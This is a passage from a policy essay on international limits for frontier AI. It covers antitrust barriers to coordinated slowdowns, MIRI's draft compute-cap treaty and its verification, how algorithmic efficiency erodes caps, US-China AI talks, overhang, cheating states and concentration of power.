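Rivals that agreed to slow down together might also break the law. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly hostile to agreements that limit output. If frontier developers agreed to train less powerful models, or to release them later, a customer could argue that they had illegally limited output.

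A concern for safety might not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable.

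A company may legally pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and may usually respond to what it sees a rival do, provided the two have not agreed on it. Companies may also lobby jointly for regulation. The legal risk is greatest for the second of Amodei's steps and for OpenAI's proposed limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes those limits as an agreement between developers with no specific role for governments. OpenAI has not specified where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

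Better information could partly replace an agreement. If the race is a stag hunt, each developer mainly needs to see that the others are going slowly. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when predicting text, so lower is better. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. But according to Diario TI, Pachocki admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the figures. Evaluators with access to several companies might be able to, but rivals that regularly exchange sensitive information can attract antitrust scrutiny.

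Congress could remove much of the legal risk by exempting AI safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements under government supervision. An exemption for AI would have to be narrow, or developers could use it to keep prices high and newcomers out. It would also allow companies to slow down together without requiring them to, so any developer could still refuse.

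## How limits on computing power would work, and the harm they could do

Only a binding limit could stop a developer that refused to slow down. Governments can enforce a limit only on something they can measure. Most proposals therefore focus on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track ideas.

### Why compute is the usual point of control

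Computing power is easier to control than some of the other things an AI developer needs. Algorithms are easy to copy, and researchers who change jobs take their ideas with them. Frontier training, however, requires thousands of specialised chips, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes their very narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that the chips also need. China is developing its own supply chain, so controls on chips may become less effective over time.

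Large data centres are hard to hide because they fill huge buildings and draw a lot of power. Scher and colleagues measure their size in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip. They think a site with 100,000 H100s would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably would be too, but they are unsure about 1,000. They expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Governments want to limit dangerous abilities, but compute is only a rough guide to them. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so governments could apply a limit on ability only once the model existed. They can apply a limit on compute before training, but it will sometimes block a harmless model or permit a harmful one.

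### A draft treaty, step by step

Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, which wants countries to halt AI development. MIRI began with technical research on AI safety and has turned more towards policy since 2023, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). MIRI's draft treaty, from November 2025, shows in detail what a strict limit would involve, though its drafters call the numbers guesses and admit that the political will does not yet exist. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

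The treaty would count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform during training. For a typical language model, a common approximation is

C = 6ND.

Here C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses at a time, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that it learns from. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the draft's cap.

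| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, then monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as safety tests and medicine | More than two years |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possible exceptions | More than ten weeks |

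The largest cluster anyone could keep outside a monitored site would be 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every larger cluster, bring it into a declared site and register the location, type and number of its chips. Countries would have to update this register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models, though some would have to use the chips remotely.

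Before a developer could start a run above 10²² FLOP, its government would have to provide all the code and data and an estimate of the FLOP the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they would allow only methods on an approved list. A technical body would coordinate this work under an executive council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China.

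Countries could also ask for surprise inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours. But the council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. MIRI's draft would partly make up for the veto by using satellites, spies and whistleblowers, with other countries offering the whistleblowers asylum. Using the veto would also arouse suspicion, but it is still a serious weakness, because the United States and China are the two countries whose compliance matters most.

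The head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once in response to an urgent danger, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only when alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that their methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They think this could take decades.

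If one member suspected another of breaking the rules, the suspected country would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities of any country trying to build superintelligence, including one that had never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters first.

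The drafters cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But neither the United States nor China could bomb the other without risking nuclear war, so the threat of force is most credible against the countries least likely to build superintelligence. Whether the treaty held between those two countries would depend mainly on how much each feared the technology and wanted the other to remain bound.

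### Permission in stages

A milder scheme would use a series of decisions instead of one long pause, as Carlsmith prefers. At each stage, a developer would submit a safety case, a documented argument that its next model will not cause a catastrophe, and an independent regulator would accept or reject it. The standards could change, for example if unapproved projects were catching up. People would get useful models sooner than under MIRI's draft, which should make the scheme easier to adopt.

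Within one country, regulating AI through safety cases would resemble regulating aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without building any, and manufacturers can keep their designs secret from one another. Between rival countries it would be much harder, because a safety case may reveal a developer's best algorithms. If the United States submitted one to an international body with Chinese staff, it would expect the algorithms to reach China and help any secret project there. The leading country could share everything, but it would then give up its lead. Carlsmith suggests that AI might help with verification, or that countries might find neutral evaluators, but he does not claim to have solved the problem.

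Rivals might have to reveal less under the strict cap, because an inspector would only need to confirm that a training run was small and used familiar methods. Under the milder scheme, someone would have to judge whether a new and more powerful system was safe, which would require access to its secrets and tests good enough to detect any danger.

Scher and colleagues also outline gradual steps toward the treaty they propose. The United States and China would start with joint declarations and research on verification. They would then set up secure communication channels, give each other confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and announce very large training runs in advance. Binding limits would come only after that.

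### How better algorithms erode a cap

A fixed cap becomes weaker as developers learn to get more from each calculation. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the time until a capped run does the work of one M times larger is

t = ln M / ln g.

For a run ten times larger, that is about 2.1 years if efficiency grows threefold a year, and 1.3 years if it grows sixfold.

Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency grows threefold a year. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. That implies efficiency grows about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The study covered models only up to 2023. Developers have since begun to use AI for much more of their research, so sixfold growth is plausible, although it lies just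 above the range. If AI made this research twice as fast, threefold growth would become ninefold.

The table shows how far governments would have to lower the draft's limits to keep models at the same level of ability.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Time until a capped run does the work of one ten times larger | Cap needed after two years | Largest unmonitored cluster after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
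| 1.8-fold (slow end of the range) | 3.9 years | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 H100s |
| 2.8-fold (central estimate) | 2.2 years | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 H100s |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of the range) | 1.4 years | 3.6 × 10²² FLOP | Less than one H100 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | Less than one H100 |

Even with threefold growth, a single H100 would exceed the limit on unmonitored clusters within three years. After a little over four years, the ban would have to start at 10²² FLOP, which the draft originally leaves unmonitored. Ordinary computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

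For this reason, their draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient or chips more powerful. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But a single discovery could still undo much of the treaty's effect. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, produced roughly two years' worth of progress at once. Even without a ban on such research, a cap on compute would help slow it because, as Carlsmith notes, researchers need compute for their experiments.

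A fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time, and the United States and China would each have a veto, so either could weaken the treaty by refusing to lower the cap. A safer design would lower the cap automatically every year unless both countries agreed to stop. Carlsmith likewise suggests that a treaty could include limits that tighten over time.

### What inspectors can check

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could verify a cap with existing technology, but only if they had continuous access to the data centres. Inspectors could check the cables between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so a data centre with slow connections could serve customers but not train a large model. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched.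 The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear facilities in a similar way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

Remote checks are less advanced. Chips could contain tamper-resistant hardware that reports what they are doing or blocks unapproved work. In 2024 Aarne and colleagues estimated that engineers would need two to five years to develop versions that could withstand tampering by a capable state. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought the estimate still applied. Under their treaty, chips that inspectors could not monitor reliably would have to stay switched off.

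Checks that separate training from use may also become less reliable. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training time producing answers, which can look like ordinary use. And if a model can do AI research, running it may be dangerous. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that any existing model could advance superintelligence much this way. By September 2026, Amodei was citing the growing use of AI to build better AI as a reason to slow down. If models can now do enough AI research to be dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them as well as how developers train them. The drafters warn that this would be more invasive and might be impossible.

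### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China have not announced negotiations on a cap, but they have agreed to talk about AI. Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, and afterwards the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence", so the name does not mean that the talks are only about systems far beyond human ability. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

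The White House did not say when the US-China channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would count or what each country would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on cases such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

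In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries were setting up the channel and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods would help a scheme like Carlsmith's, because both countries would have to accept the same evidence that a model was safe.

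None of this limits how fast either country trains new models. Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route in which an emergency channel comes early, well before any cap. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's results might be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. The talks could still help each government learn how seriously the other takes the danger, which it would need to know before agreeing to a cap.

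### Keeping safety research going

A cap also has to leave room for safety research, which Carlsmith considers the main purpose of restraint. Having AI do much of this research would require capable models and a lot of compute. MIRI's draft would let researchers run existing models and apply to exceed the cap for safety tests. But it would normally limit further training of those models to 10²³ FLOP, and many methods of making a model safer involve further training. The restrictions on research could also hinder safety work. A technique that makes a model better at following instructions may also make it more capable, so officials would have to decide which effect mattered more.

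Scher and colleagues would accept these obstacles more readily, because they doubt that AI can be relied on to solve alignment. A system strong enough to help much may not be trustworthy. They therefore want a treaty that could last for decades. Carlsmith doubts that countries could sustain one for that long, and thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for research. How strict a cap should be depends partly on whether one expects AI to speed up safety research.

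### Overhang

A slowdown could be followed by a sudden jump because of overhang, the chips and algorithms that accumulate unused during the slowdown. Suppose that during a three-year cap, the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and the efficiency of algorithms triples every year. Developers would then have eight times as many chips and algorithms 27 times as efficient, so their training runs could use 216 times as much effective computing power as before. Without the cap, they might have reached the same point through a series of intermediate models that gave people time to learn and adapt.

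A treaty could make the jump much smaller. Under MIRI's draft, the council could limit chip production, and the restrictions on research should slow efficiency gains. If the stock of chips stayed constant and efficiency grew by only 50% a year, the jump after three years would be 3.4-fold. Governments could also lift the cap gradually. Five threefold increases would cover even the 216-fold gap, and evaluators could test the new models after each increase.

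Gradual release works only if the treaty ends in an orderly way. If a country withdrew during a crisis, it could immediately use whatever capacity it had accumulated. Scher and colleagues considered destroying AI chips and closing the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI. Keeping chips in service therefore leaves some overhang, even if nobody develops a better algorithm.

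### An advantage for states that cheat

A state that secretly exceeded the cap might gain an advantage over those that obeyed it. On the drafters' assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so 1,000 would take about 12 days. Those 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which most governments could afford. The drafters are unsure whether anyone could find a data centre of that size. Building superintelligence would probably take far more compute than a cluster of that size could provide, but a large secret project could become more dangerous each year as its algorithms improved.

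Carlsmith calculates that if a leading developer paused, a project with a tenth of its compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half, assuming the central estimate of algorithmic progress. He compares the problem to that of the biological weapons convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated for many years with a huge programme. Governments that kept to the chip limit might still continue algorithmic research in secret because each expected the others to do so.

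The cap would still slow down a cheater, who would have to obtain chips secretly and keep the project small enough to hide. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophic AI this way for at least a few years, possibly longer. But Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about other countries, the pause might last a couple of years.

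Countries could also make cheating or withdrawal less attractive. Sales records and whistleblowers could reveal clusters too small for satellites to find. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's large clusters, though their draft does not include them. Without a treaty, countries could threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects, an idea that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Carlsmith considers this dangerously unstable, partly because countries might find effective defences against sabotage.

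An authoritarian state could benefit from an agreement even if nobody cheated. If democratic countries are ahead, a slowdown gives others time to catch up, and inspections may reveal some of the democracies' secrets. A perfect freeze would preserve their lead, but Carlsmith thinks democracies could lose some or all of it under a real agreement, and he criticises advocates of restraint who deny this.

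### Who would hold the power

Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would receive all the inspection data and hold a veto over every important decision. Other countries could suggest amendments, but only those two could adopt them. A country that refused to join would lose access to new AI chips. For Kenyans, two foreign governments would set the pace of AI instead of a few foreign companies.

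The danger would be greater if governments merged all advanced AI development into a single international project. The same group might then approve new systems, own them and punish anyone who built a competitor. Carlsmith also fears plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI to gain military dominance and then forces the rest of the world to slow down.

Scher and colleagues reply that racing ahead would probably concentrate power much more. If a private company built a superintelligence it could control, one to ten people might command it. They suggest limiting abuse under the treaty through narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. Carlsmith adds separate oversight bodies and expiry dates. The reply is persuasive if superintelligence is fairly close. If AI instead spreads slowly, like electricity, governments would gain new powers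 to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

Some people would rather protect freedom by giving everyone access to powerful AI. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) describes a gradual way to do this. Developers would give everyone an AI assistant, then release each improved version to everyone before starting on the next. No version could be powerful enough to defeat all the earlier ones combined, so a developer that kept one for itself could not overpower everyone else.

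Dickens gives this approach perhaps a 1–10% chance of avoiding that danger and would prefer a pause. He points out that countries would still need a binding agreement to keep each improvement small, monitoring of chips, and a way to shut down data centres. His preference may bias his comparison, but the point seems right, because a plan to spread power evenly still requires somebody powerful enough to stop a developer from racing ahead.

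The surveillance needed to enforce a limit could also become oppressive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been useful or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make at home from simple materials. Preventing its use might require nearly complete surveillance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software and officials watch for anyone building a weapon. He offers this as an illustration of what prevention might take, not simply as a recommendation.

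Ordinary policing might not be enough. If 10,000 groups could build a catastrophic AI system and one in 1,000 tried each year, there would be ten attempts a year. Even if the police had a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeded would be almost 10% a year, and about 63% over a decade.

Developing frontier AI still takes a great many chips, unlike making Bostrom's homemade bomb. While it does, inspectors can concentrate on data centres and leave most people's computers alone. Better algorithms would gradually reduce the number of chips needed. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithmic research would be much more frightening than monitoring chips. A government unwilling to watch people that closely could still support a cap for a few years, but it would have to plan for the cap becoming less effective.
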